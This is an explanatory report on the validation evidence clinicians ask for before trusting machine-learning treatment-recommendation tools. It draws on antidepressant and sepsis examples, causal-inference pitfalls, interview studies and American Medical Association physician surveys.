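# What validation evidence clinicians say they need before trusting a machine-learning treatment-recommendation tool

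## Treatment-recommendation tools and the meanings of "validated"

A treatment-recommendation tool is software that suggests or ranks treatments for an individual patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. It runs on either a conventional statistical model or one fitted to large amounts of data by machine learning. "Clinician" here means anyone who makes treatment decisions with patients, including nurse practitioners, psychologists and residents (doctors in specialist training) as well as senior physicians. Clinicians asked by researchers what would make them rely on such a tool mostly want proof that patients do better. Developers mostly publish measures of how well a model predicts, which Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) note in *Machine learning in medicine* are the usual reported results for medical machine learning. Clinicians and developers each use the word "validated"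 for their own kind of evidence.

### Two decisions: an antidepressant, and fluids in sepsis

Most mental health care happens in primary care, and choosing an antidepressant there is largely trial and error. *Risk-managed antidepressant prescribing in primary care mental health* (Jerjes, Harding and Klingbajl, 2026) describes the routine, in which the clinician starts a common drug, watches symptoms and side effects, then switches or adds something if the patient has not improved enough. It recommends checking whether the patient tolerates the drug at one to two weeks and judging the response at four to six weeks. A patient can therefore spend a month or more on a drug that doesn't work. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) advises clinician and patient to decide together, weighing the response to earlier drugs, other illnesses, cost and the risk of adverse events (harmful or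 unwanted medical events during treatment). That usually leaves several drugs to choose from.

A tool for this decision takes in facts about the patient and returns a ranked list. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, a web application called PETRUSHKA. It uses the patient's age, symptom severity, other illnesses, current medicines and the side effects they would mind most. To forecast symptoms, the developers first modelled how a particular patient would fare on fluoxetine from the primary care records of 187,757 English patients taking it. They then used 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants to estimate how the other antidepressants compare with fluoxetine. Adding this comparison to the fluoxetine forecast gives an expected result for each drug. The tool then combines symptom relief,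 the chance that the patient stops the drug and the side effects into a single score, weighting the three equally.

Sepsis moves much faster. It is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall too low to supply them with enough blood. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both too much and too little fluid can do harm. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline panel, suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about two litres for a 70-kilogram person, followed by vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. If blood flow is still poor after that much fluid, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on patient factors such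 as heart failure. Researchers have also not fully established when to start norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026).

The best-known tool for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built an interface for it and describe how it works in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. The model divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, it uses vital signs and laboratory values to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor doses. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate, from many past sequences of actions, which action in each state leads to the best eventual result, in this case survival, and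 recommends that action.

### Why a diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment

Researchers can test a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of cancer by counting how often it agrees with biopsy results or a panel of radiologists. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that treatment-recommendation tools have no such "ground truth". The best treatment is often unclear because clinical evidence is missing or experts disagree.

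There is a deeper difficulty, and more expert time would not remove it. A patient takes sertraline and feels better after six weeks. She might have felt better on mirtazapine too, or sooner, or with no drug at all. Nobody saw those six weeks. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) gives the standard notation for this, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each patient *i* has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) with the treatment and Y_i(0) without it, and the effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference:

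τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Since a patient either receives the treatment or does not, one of the two outcomes is always missing. Trying the drugs in turn does not supply it, because the first drug and the passing weeks have already changed the patient by the time the second is given. The problem is worse in sepsis, where each dose of fluid changes the patient's condition before the clinician's next decision, and survival is observed only once, after dozens of such decisions.

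### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a treatment

A model can predict patient outcomes very accurately and still be a poor guide to treatment. Its predictions come from past records, which reflect the treatment decisions made at the time, so it estimates the chance of an outcome if clinicians keep treating patients as they did then.

van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) show where this can lead, in *From algorithms to action*, with an example from advanced lung cancer. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. It correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a shorter time to live. A clinician who sees the forecast might decide that such a patient will not live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy, and withhold it. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the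 treatment are those who stood to gain most. They die sooner, and the model goes on looking accurate, since it had forecast an early death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) takes its title from this kind of case.

The opposite error is also possible. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a pneumonia model intended to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the past because hospitals treated them intensively, and sending them home would have removed that care.

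Adding the treatment to the model as one more input does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues use a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. The drug is very unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model leaves out. That history is a confounder, meaning that it influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

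An ordinary prediction model estimates P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y among past patients with characteristics X. Recommending a treatment requires P(Y | do(T), X), the chance of Y if a clinician gave such patients treatment T, regardless of how their treatment would normally be chosen. Weisenthal (2025) uses this notation in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, with statins as his example. He adds that even a perfect estimate of heart attack risk would not determine the best choice for a particular person, because patients differ in how much they mind side effects.

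Researchers can try to estimate treatment effects from patient records, but the records must meet strict conditions. Similar patients must have received different treatments. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that if every clinician follows the same clear guideline, the records contain no information about how patients would have done on the alternative. The records must also include every confounder, and researchers cannot confirm this by analyzing the records. Weisenthal gives the example of a statin study that lacks data on patients' socioeconomic status. The study would produce a wrong answer, and researchers could not detect the error from the data.

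A model trained to recommend what doctors usually prescribe may score high on concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matches the clinician's choice. But if doctors do not know how to treat the disease, the model cannot learn how to treat it by copying them.

### Two meanings of "validated"

Machine-learning researchers usually train a model on one set of data, tune its settings on another, and test the finished model on new cases. Some use "validation" for the tuning and others for the test, an inconsistency that *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020) documents in medical imaging. In the second sense, a validated model is one that performs well on data not used to build it. When those data are the records of patients whose treatment is already over, the test is called a retrospective validation. The result is often reported as an AUROC, which is the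 chance that the model scores a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Under the rules for medical devices, validation means objective evidence that the device meets its users' needs and its intended use, taking its risks and benefits into account, according to *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (2025). A treatment-recommendation tool is intended to help clinicians treat people. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) concludes that accuracy is not enough for any rule that turns a prediction into a decision, and that using the rule has to lead to better outcomes.

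Some researchers treat the two meanings as stages of one process. *From hype to reality* (2018) lists internal validation on the original group of patients, external validation on an independent group, and then a prospective trial against standard care. Few models complete this process because it is slow and expensive. So a developer and a general practitioner may both use "validated" correctly but mean different things. The developer may mean that an antidepressant tool predicted symptom scores well in records set aside for testing, while the general practitioner may take it to mean that patients on the tool's choices recovered sooner.

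### Randomised trials and the ranking of evidence

Hospital records might show that the sepsis patients who received the most fluid died most often. Clinicians tend to give more fluid to sicker patients, so this pattern would appear even if the fluid did no harm. An analyst can adjust for blood pressure or for lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

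Randomisation deals with this by taking the choice away from the doctor. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* (Howe, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol of one such trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which calls for 1,000 patients with septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) in emergency departments in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. A central web-based system randomly assigns each patient either to less fluid with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Staff cannot learn the assignment in advance, so they cannot steer a frail patient towards the option they favour. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average in everything, including what nobody measured, so a difference in outcome beyond chance must come from the treatment. Staff do know which treatment they are giving, because the fluid cannot be disguised. Partly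 for that reason, the investigators chose the number of days, out of 90, that a patient spends alive and out of hospital as the main outcome, since it leaves little room for opinion.

In an outcome trial, investigators randomise access to a tool and compare patients' health with that of a group receiving usual care, in which clinicians decide without the tool. Ostinelli and colleagues designed theirs to compare PETRUSHKA with usual care in 504 patients with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK. A cluster trial instead randomises groups of clinicians. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call it the ultimate test of a model's effect on practice, because it measures all the effects of introducing the model, including whether clinicians follow its recommendations. They also describe a cheaper check that uses an existing trial of the treatments. The analyst finds the patients whose randomly assigned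 treatment matched what the tool would have recommended and averages their outcomes. This gives a fair estimate of how good the advice is, but does not show whether anyone would follow it.

Medicine ranks randomized trials above observational studies because trials assign treatment by chance, while observational studies rely on the unverifiable assumption that the treatment groups are comparable after adjustment. The wording of the 2026 sepsis guideline reflects this caution. Windsor (2026) explains in *Hot off the presses*, a summary for emergency physicians, that the panel writes "recommend" for strong advice and "suggest" for conditional advice. The panel also grades its certainty in the evidence. That certainty is high for using norepinephrine before dopamine, low for the suggested 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, and very low for giving fluids before vasopressors. A very low grade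 may mean only that no reliable study exists. Howe and colleagues cite the thin evidence and the varied practice around it as their reason for running a trial.

Trials tend to be small and to exclude complicated patients. They also estimate average effects, so a drug that does better in a trial may still be wrong for a particular patient. Treatment-recommendation tools are built largely to address this problem. Still, a good trial can show that a treatment works even if no one understands how. Yoon and colleagues observe that trial results lead doctors to prescribe many drugs whose mechanism is unknown. They doubt that trial results alone would persuade clinicians to accept an opaque model in the same way, and think clinicians will also want reasons for each recommendation.

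### Trust, and when it is warranted

Social scientists often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party (quoted in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, 2023). A clinician who trusts a treatment-recommendation tool is willing to act on a recommendation they cannot fully check. They cannot fully check it because they never see how the patient would have fared under the other option. This vulnerability is unusual because the clinician answers for the decision, while the patient bears most of the harm if it goes wrong.

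Trust that exceeds a system's ability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when it is caused by the system's actual ability to do what people trust it to do. They propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If a clinician trusts a tool because of its polished screens, making the model worse won't reduce that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the tool is good. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines the related term "calibrated trust" as confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do.

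In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) report that an interdisciplinary panel of 18 experts reached much the same view about health care. They say that only warranted trust should be promoted, and that institutions should concentrate on using AI systems in a trustworthy way. Marketing can raise trust without changing the tool.

Jacovi and colleagues add that people trust a system to do some particular thing, which they call a contract. When users cannot follow a model's reasoning, their trust rests on its evaluation, which has to test that contract. Good forecasts on unseen records can warrant a general practitioner's trust that PETRUSHKA predicts symptom scores well. They do not test whether the practitioner's patients will recover sooner, or stay on the drug long enough to recover at all, which is a separate contract.

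## What clinicians ask for in interviews and design studies

Several research teams have shown clinicians a treatment-recommendation tool, usually a prototype, and asked what would lead them to rely on it. Two of these studies cover evidence in the most detail, one on choosing antidepressants in primary care and the other on fluids and vasopressors for sepsis in intensive care.

### An antidepressant tool in primary care

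Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021), in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, interviewed clinicians at a large academic medical centre in two rounds. The first round had ten volunteers (six physicians, three residents and a nurse practitioner), who had prescribed antidepressants for 12.5 years on average. Half of each 30-minute session covered how the clinicians currently choose a drug, and the other half covered a mock-up of a tool.

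The mock-up showed an invented patient and two machine-learning forecasts. A "stability score" gave the chance that the patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months, and a "dropout score" gave the chance of stopping treatment early. A chart listed the entries in the patient's medical record that had contributed most to each score. The tool also marked drugs as favourable or unfavourable for the patient, but these labels came from rules that two specialists in psychiatric drugs had written, such as favouring bupropion for someone with poor concentration.

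The clinicians seldom brought up trust, which surprised the researchers. When asked about it directly, they said that appointments left them no time to judge whether a prediction was trustworthy. Primary care visits in the United States last about 20 minutes on average. The clinicians expected to decide once whether to trust a tool, and they said that a new technology would need substantial validation in randomised trials. One wanted to know "how you validated your data, how you validated your model", though not in great detail. Another would be comfortable if a major medical society put the tool forward and colleagues reported that it worked.

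A trial measures what happens to patients, while a colleague passes on an impression that may or may not come from a trial. Jacobs and colleagues do not say how many of the ten asked for trials, and neither clinician they quote on the subject uses the word "trial". The second round produced a much more specific request.

The clinicians found the mock-up's charts of record entries unhelpful. One said the entries "just feel a little random" and doubted they would change what to do for the patient. Between rounds, the designers replaced the charts with a link labelled "how dropout is calculated", which opened a page listing the steps taken to validate the model. They intended to add trial protocols, results and publications to the page as evidence came in.

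Eight clinicians tried the new version, four of them from the first round. Again, few raised trust unprompted, but the link interested them and led them to discuss the validation they would expect. A clinician with 41 years of prescribing experience gave the fullest answer, saying it would be "amazing" to see that patients respond better to treatment when clinicians use the algorithm. The clinician said it would also matter if patients were more likely to take their medication as prescribed, or less likely to develop side effects that make them stop, and added, "It would be nice to do a trial with outcomes like that."

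Everything on this list is a patient outcome, and a model can predict an outcome accurately without improving it. If the mock-up's dropout score were perfect, every patient it flagged would stop the drug and nobody else would. Its AUROC would be 1, but just as many patients would stop as before, and the clinician was asking whether fewer would.

That depends on what clinicians do with the forecast, which was not obvious to those in the study. One clinician could not say what they would do differently for a high score and a low one. Others suggested a call from the clinic after two weeks, or a pharmacist following up by phone. The stability score made some uneasy. One said a high score might lead them to space later appointments further apart. Another worried that a patient rated as stable might be "suffering at home with side effects" and not get in touch. An accurate forecast could harm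 patients in this way, and researchers would find out only by following the patients whose clinicians had seen it.

### A sepsis tool in intensive care

Sivaraman and colleagues used real recommendations from their copy of the AI Clinician. They recruited 24 intensive-care clinicians from one academic hospital system in the eastern United States: 15 senior physicians, six advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) and three fellows (doctors in specialist training).

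Each clinician reviewed four real patients from a public database of hospital records while thinking aloud. For each patient, they chose whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor. They decided the first case without help. For the second, they saw the model's recommendation in a sentence. The third case added a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. The fourth replaced that chart with five possible treatments ranked by the model's score, with colours showing how often past clinicians had chosen each one.

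The researchers deliberately picked moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. Participants who saw a recommendation matched the model on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw, compared with 33% for those who saw no recommendation. Each percentage covers 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions, and the study was too small to tell it from chance. The 42% also doesn't show how often clinicians would follow the model in everyday practice, because the researchers left out cases in which the model and most clinicians agree.

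The average hides how differently people behaved. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups from the transcripts:

- **Ignore (seven clinicians).** The recommendation changed none of their 21 decisions, and in three of those they never mentioned it.
- **Negotiate (twelve clinicians).** They took some of the advice and left the rest. One might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, or give the fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. Half of their 36 decisions still owed nothing to the tool.
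- **Consider (three clinicians).** They either took the advice whole or set it aside. They took it in three of nine decisions, mainly when they were unsure themselves.
- **Rely (two clinicians).** They accepted some part of the advice every time.

Seniority did not seem to explain who fell where. Both of the clinicians who always accepted something were senior physicians.

The size of the negotiating group matters for validation. Participants who saw a recommendation agreed with the majority of senior physicians 50% of the time, compared with 63% for those who did not see one. But of the 36 assisted decisions that departed from the majority, only six fully matched the model. The advice seems to have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without bringing them to the recommended one. Evidence that the model's choices are good would not cover the treatments these patients would have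 received, which were neither the model's choice nor what the clinicians would have chosen on their own.

### Disagreement over how to test the sepsis tool

Like the primary care clinicians, several participants said they would make up their minds about the tool before using it. They would read about its methods and then either adopt it or, as one put it, "shoot holes in it". Another said that a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes would make the tool "kind of useful". Sivaraman and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues had also found that clinicians need to understand a tool's overall design and validation before they can trust it on a single case.

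The clinicians disagreed about what the validation should consist of. Two suggested a randomised trial of whether the tool's second opinion improves care. Two others suggested checking whether patients did better when their clinicians had accepted the tool's recommendations. One thought the tool should learn to reproduce the clinician's own decisions, and said that if it matched 95% of them, it could be left to run and "you don't have to wake up".

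The same study contains a reason to distrust the check on accepted recommendations as a substitute for a trial. The negotiating clinicians were more willing to follow surprising advice when the patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of stable patients and 40% of deteriorating patients die regardless of treatment. Clinicians accept the advice for 80 stable patients and 20 deteriorating ones, and reject it for 20 stable patients and 80 deteriorating ones. Mortality is then 16% when they accept the advice and 34% when they reject it, so the tool appears to halve mortality even though it has no effect.

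Matching the clinician's decisions is a reasonable test for a tool meant to save effort, but it can't show that the tool improves on the clinician, because the clinician is the standard. The result also depends on the user. The clinician who proposed this test was "highly suspect of what other people do". The participants who decided without the tool agreed with the majority of the senior physicians only 63% of the time, so a tool that faithfully reproduced one clinician's practice would often look wrong to another.

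A randomised trial still works when clinicians negotiate with a tool's recommendations, because it measures how patients fared whatever clinicians did with the advice. But clinicians who do not yet trust the tool may ignore it during the trial meant to earn their trust. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that developers and clinicians select particular recommendations for particular kinds of patient, validate each separately, and introduce them in stages. The behaviour of the study's participants supports this approach. They tended to be equally trusting or sceptical of the tool whatever the patient, so users can't be relied on to discover where it goes wrong.

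The participants said that knowing about a model's quality in advance would not override their judgement of an individual patient, so even good trial results would leave the final decision to the clinician. Much of that judgement concerned whether the advice looked like normal practice. Eight of them expected the tool to follow the sepsis guidelines, and one rejected its advice because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Another compared a suggested dose of 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The complaint about the dose was fair, because the model's fluid levels came from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid. The objection to early vasopressors is weaker, since researchers have not settled when to start them, and clinicians who reject every departure from the guidelines would also reject advice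 that could improve on them.

### Requests from other specialties

Clinicians considering other kinds of tools put more weight on accuracy and on whose records were used to build the model. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about decision-support tools in general. They showed everyone documentation for the same model in three formats: a Model Card, a short summary written mainly for developers; Model Facts, a label for clinicians that borrows from drug information boxes; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals.

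Most participants first wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. Mingels and colleagues describe a mismatch that led to inadequate recommendations. A tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment, but another research group used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, which it was not designed to do. The clinicians asked where the records came from, whom the developers had left out, and whether some types of patient were rare in the data. For example, a cancer model trained almost entirely on patients at one stage of lymph node spread might not suit a patient at the next stage.

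Clinicians also asked how many patients the developers had used. One wanted the number "so I can estimate how good it is". Size is only a partial guide to quality, because a larger dataset reduces random error but does not correct for a missing confounder, as the New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk shows.

The Dutch clinicians were not satisfied with AUROC, the usual headline figure. AUROC summarises a model over every possible cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk", but a clinic has to use one. The figures that matter at that cut-off are sensitivity, the share of patients who will have the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of the other patients whom it does not flag. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 can still be poor if the balance between the two is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what such figures mean but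 "can't immediately say whether it's good or not". Several wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment decision on, but the participants did not agree on an answer. Sensitivity and specificity cannot settle this by themselves, because they measure how well a model predicts an outcome, not the effect of a treatment.

In *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people about a tool for patients on chemotherapy. The tool uses blood results from two treatment cycles to predict whether the liver or kidneys will deteriorate, so that clinicians could test low-risk patients less often and watch the others more closely. It does not choose a treatment. The participants wanted proof of its sensitivity and specificity, and testing on a range of drug regimens and cancer types. They also wanted developers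 to have built it on data from patients with varied backgrounds, like the patients they treat. Some doubted that blood results alone could capture diet, exercise or other illnesses.

Seven of the 18 took part in a focus group that included clinicians and administrators. They asked for evidence beyond the model itself, on patients' quality of life, staff time, and the tool's costs and savings. Fewer blood tests would be a benefit only if nobody missed a failing kidney as a result, and predictive accuracy does not show how staff would behave once they tested less often.

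Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, heard a similar mix of views from six doctors, 11 pharmacists and five informaticians (specialists in health data systems) at three Australian hospitals. The interviews covered tools that score inpatients for the risk of harm from their medicines, so that staff know whose prescriptions to review first. The clinicians thought such a tool would be useful for setting priorities if it was accurate and evidence-based. They also wanted to see how it arrived at its scores, and one theme of the interviews was adoption "only when value is demonstrated". Liaw and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians and staff about an AI tool for diabetes, and they ranked improved health and accuracy as the most important factors for adoption.

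*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports on five psychologists at a public clinic in Denmark that offers online cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients apply by questionnaire, and the psychologists decide whom to interview and whether the programme for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia would fit. The researchers' model predicts the programme. The psychologists would let it pass clear cases through to an interview, but not turn anyone away or make a diagnosis. They wanted assurance that it took suicide risk into account, and they wanted it to read what patients write in their own words, which it could not do. They also said that future use would depend on proof of its validity, and that they would want continuing evaluation data after that.

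| Who | Decision | Evidence they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinicians, 10 and then 8 (Jacobs and colleagues) | Which antidepressant to prescribe, and how closely to follow the patient | Randomised trials; better response, better adherence, fewer side effects that lead patients to stop; backing from colleagues and medical societies |
| 24 intensive-care clinicians (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | A randomised trial, or better outcomes when clinicians accept the advice, or a match with the clinician's own decisions |
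| 5 psychologists (Kelly and colleagues) | Whom to interview, and for which online therapy | Proof of validity and continuing evaluation; attention to suicide risk |
| 8 hospital clinicians and 8 AI experts (Mingels and colleagues) | Decisions with AI support in general | Origin, size and exclusions of the training data; sensitivity and specificity; clear limits of use |
| 18 cancer clinicians and administrators (Ercia and colleagues) | How closely to monitor liver and kidneys during chemotherapy | Sensitivity and specificity; tests across drug regimens and varied patients; quality of life, staff time and cost |
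| 22 doctors, pharmacists and informaticians (Lam and colleagues) | Whose medicines to review first | Accuracy, a visible basis for the scores, demonstrated value |
| Clinicians and staff (Liaw and colleagues) | Care for patients at risk of poorly controlled diabetes | Better health and accuracy |

Clinicians ask most explicitly for evidence on patient outcomes when a tool recommends treatment. When a tool forecasts a risk, they ask more about accuracy, which makes sense because records show whether a forecast came true. But clinicians also wanted to know whether the diabetes and chemotherapy tools, which make forecasts, would improve patient outcomes.

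### How the researchers obtained these answers

Some of the difference between the rows of the table comes from what the researchers showed and asked people. Mingels and colleagues showed people three documents about prediction models, and people talked about what such documents contain. The primary care clinician listed patient outcomes after the designers had put a page about validation on the screen. The Danish interview guide included a question about whether seeing how often the model had been right in earlier cases would help the psychologists trust it, and a professional seems unlikely to say no to that.

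The interviewers also had a stake in the tools. One of the Danish psychologists' interviewers had designed the model. In England, both interviewers worked for the company that had developed the tool's web platform, as its implementation manager and product manager. The two who interviewed the Australian staff had helped develop the tool they used as an example. People may be less critical of a tool when talking to someone who helped build it. "I would need to see a trial" may also be a polite way of saying no. If so, a trial would not change the answer.

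The studies described in most detail had between five and 24 participants, all volunteers. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, of whom 18 declined or dropped out, and they note that people who agree to such interviews tend to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Studies of this size can show what clinicians ask for but not how common each request is, so the two intensive-care clinicians who suggested a randomised trial can't tell us what share of the profession wants one. Most participants also worked in academic or specialist hospitals. Sivaraman and colleagues say that their participants were probably more used to clinical protocols and AI tools than most clinicians, and that they do not know whether this made them easier or harder to persuade.

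None of the participants was treating a live patient with the tool. Asking for a trial is easy in an interview, and in the same sessions participants sometimes acted on less evidence than they asked for. One Danish psychologist, undecided about a fictional patient with signs of both depression and social anxiety, adopted the model's answer early on but later remarked, "I don't know how reliable or valid the model is." The intensive-care clinicians who always accepted some part of the sepsis advice had also seen no evidence that it helped patients.

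### Whether an explanation can stand in for validation

An explanation here is information about why a model gave a particular output for a particular patient, such as the charts that the primary care clinicians disliked. Validation tests how well a tool performs across many patients. Researchers disagree about how far explanations can make up for a lack of validation, and the Danish study contains the best argument for explanations.

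Kelly and colleagues had trained their model on the questionnaires of 1,068 patients, with the psychologists' own past choices as the right answers. On patients set aside for testing, it distinguished each of the four programmes from the rest with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98. The psychologists in the study saw plots of how confident the model was and how much its confidence varied, and a chart of the answers that counted for and against each programme, but none of these performance figures. They came to trust the model a good deal from the plots and chart, and took a wide or overlapping plot as a sign that the team should look at the case. One fictional patient puzzled them because the scores on all the questionnaires were low. The model suggested specific phobia, and the chart showed that the patient had answered yes to a question about having a phobia, which several of the psychologists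 had overlooked and a figure for average accuracy could not have shown them.

The primary care clinicians also wanted reasons when a result surprised them. The redesigned mock-up predicted a high risk of dropout for a middle-aged woman who seemed perfectly ordinary to one clinician. Another asked whether she would stop because of side effects or because the drug would not work, since these would call for different responses. When the tool favoured nortriptyline, an older drug that the clinicians rarely choose early on, one said they would step back and consider whether the patient had migraines or other pain. Most of the clinicians abandoned recommendations that conflicted with what they knew. Although Jacobs and colleagues had removed the charts, they concluded that in such cases a tool should offer an explanation on demand that compares its advice with the current guideline and gives the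 reasons for any difference.

They objected to explaining every prediction, which takes time that clinicians do not have. They and an earlier group led by Yang, which worked on a tool for decisions about artificial heart implants, both found that lists of contributing features did not help clinicians decide what to do. Such lists show correlations, but clinicians want causes. One of the Danish psychologists similarly complained that the chart "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". According to Sivaraman and colleagues, the heart-implant work also found that expert clinicians were hard to persuade without formal validation.

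A more serious objection is that explanations can raise trust whether or not the tool deserves it. Sivaraman and colleagues cite several experiments that found this, and note that explanation methods can give sensible-looking reasons for wrong predictions. In their own study, the chart of measurements raised clinicians' ratings of the tool's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the bare sentence, but hardly changed what they chose. The chart showed only how the model had classified the patient, with no evidence that the recommended treatment would work.

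The ranked list of treatments raised a similar problem. One clinician asked whether a higher score meant that patients had had better outcomes, and decided to follow the list because "the data looked pretty good". The clinician had taken the scores as evidence for the recommendation, but they were part of the recommendation itself, estimated by the model from past records. No one had tested the model's advice in live care.

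A model's agreement with clinicians can mislead them in the same way. One of the Danish psychologists trusted the model more after using it, "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The doubt was justified, because Kelly and colleagues had trained the model to reproduce the choices of the clinic's psychologists, so it would tend to agree with them even when they shared a mistake.

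Another approach is to show clinicians published research alongside the advice. When doctors disagree about a case, they look up studies and weigh how good each one is and how closely it fits the patient, according to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague*, which describes a later project by Yang and colleagues. Their prototype copies this habit. It lists the patient's history and test results on one side and the AI's suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies, each with a short summary by the language model GPT-3. In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025), 30 health professionals tried a system that combined charts, a chatbot and scientific evidence to explain a patient's risk of diabetes. The researchers found that adding the evidence helped calibrate trust in the system's decisions.

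Clinicians already know how to judge these studies, but the studies evaluate a treatment, while the tool chooses one for a particular patient. A trial showing that mirtazapine relieves depression does not show that a tool recommending it for this patient has chosen better than the doctor would have.

How useful an explanation is therefore depends on whether the clinician can check it. The psychologists could look up the patient's answer about phobias and see some merit in the model's advice. An intensive-care doctor can confirm that a patient's blood pressure is falling, as the chart shows, but cannot tell whether another half-litre of fluid will save the patient's life. Advice of that kind can be checked only against the outcomes of other patients.

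## Surveys of clinicians, and what an endorsement tells them

Surveys can, in principle, show how common a request for a particular kind of evidence is, which interviews with a few dozen volunteers can't. But most recent surveys ask about AI in medicine as a whole, and only a few ask clinicians to imagine a tool that recommends a treatment.

### The American Medical Association's surveys

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, surveyed physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* had 1,692 respondents between mid-January and early February. The AMA does not report how many physicians it invited, so the response rate is unknown. The questions covered AI of every kind, and respondents most often reported using it to summarise research and standards of care (39%).

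Physicians could pick two answers to a question about the "level or type of evidence" they look for when deciding whether to use an AI tool. Half picked peer-reviewed literature, 40% picked US clinical trials showing efficacy, and 24% picked openness about physicians' role in developing the tool.

Only 422 physicians answered that question, probably because it went only to those who had already asked for clinical evidence. The AMA had first asked 1,262 physicians what would help them most when evaluating or introducing an AI tool, again with two choices, and 33%, or about 420, picked clinical evidence. If these are the same physicians, those who named clinical trials were about 170 of the 1,262, or 13%. Other choices included a step-by-step guide to introducing the tool (25%) and access to experts and practices that had succeeded with one (24%).

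The two leading answers also overlap. Journals publish both trials and studies of how well a model predicts past records, so a physician who asks for peer-reviewed literature could mean either.

The AMA also asked physicians how important various features would be in getting them to adopt a tool. The table shows the share who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. The 2024 figures come from the AMA's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), a survey of 1,183 physicians. A dash marks a figure missing from the 2026 report.

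| Feature of the tool | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted entity validates its safety and efficacy and monitors them over time | 82% | 88% |
| Proven as good as traditional care, or better | 81% | – |
| Safety and efficacy shown in peer-reviewed publications | 77% | – |
| The physician understands its inputs and outputs | 58% | – |
| It is the standard of care | 56% | – |
| Leaders in the practice or specialty recommend it | 50% | 48% |
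| Other physicians they know use it | 46% | 44% |

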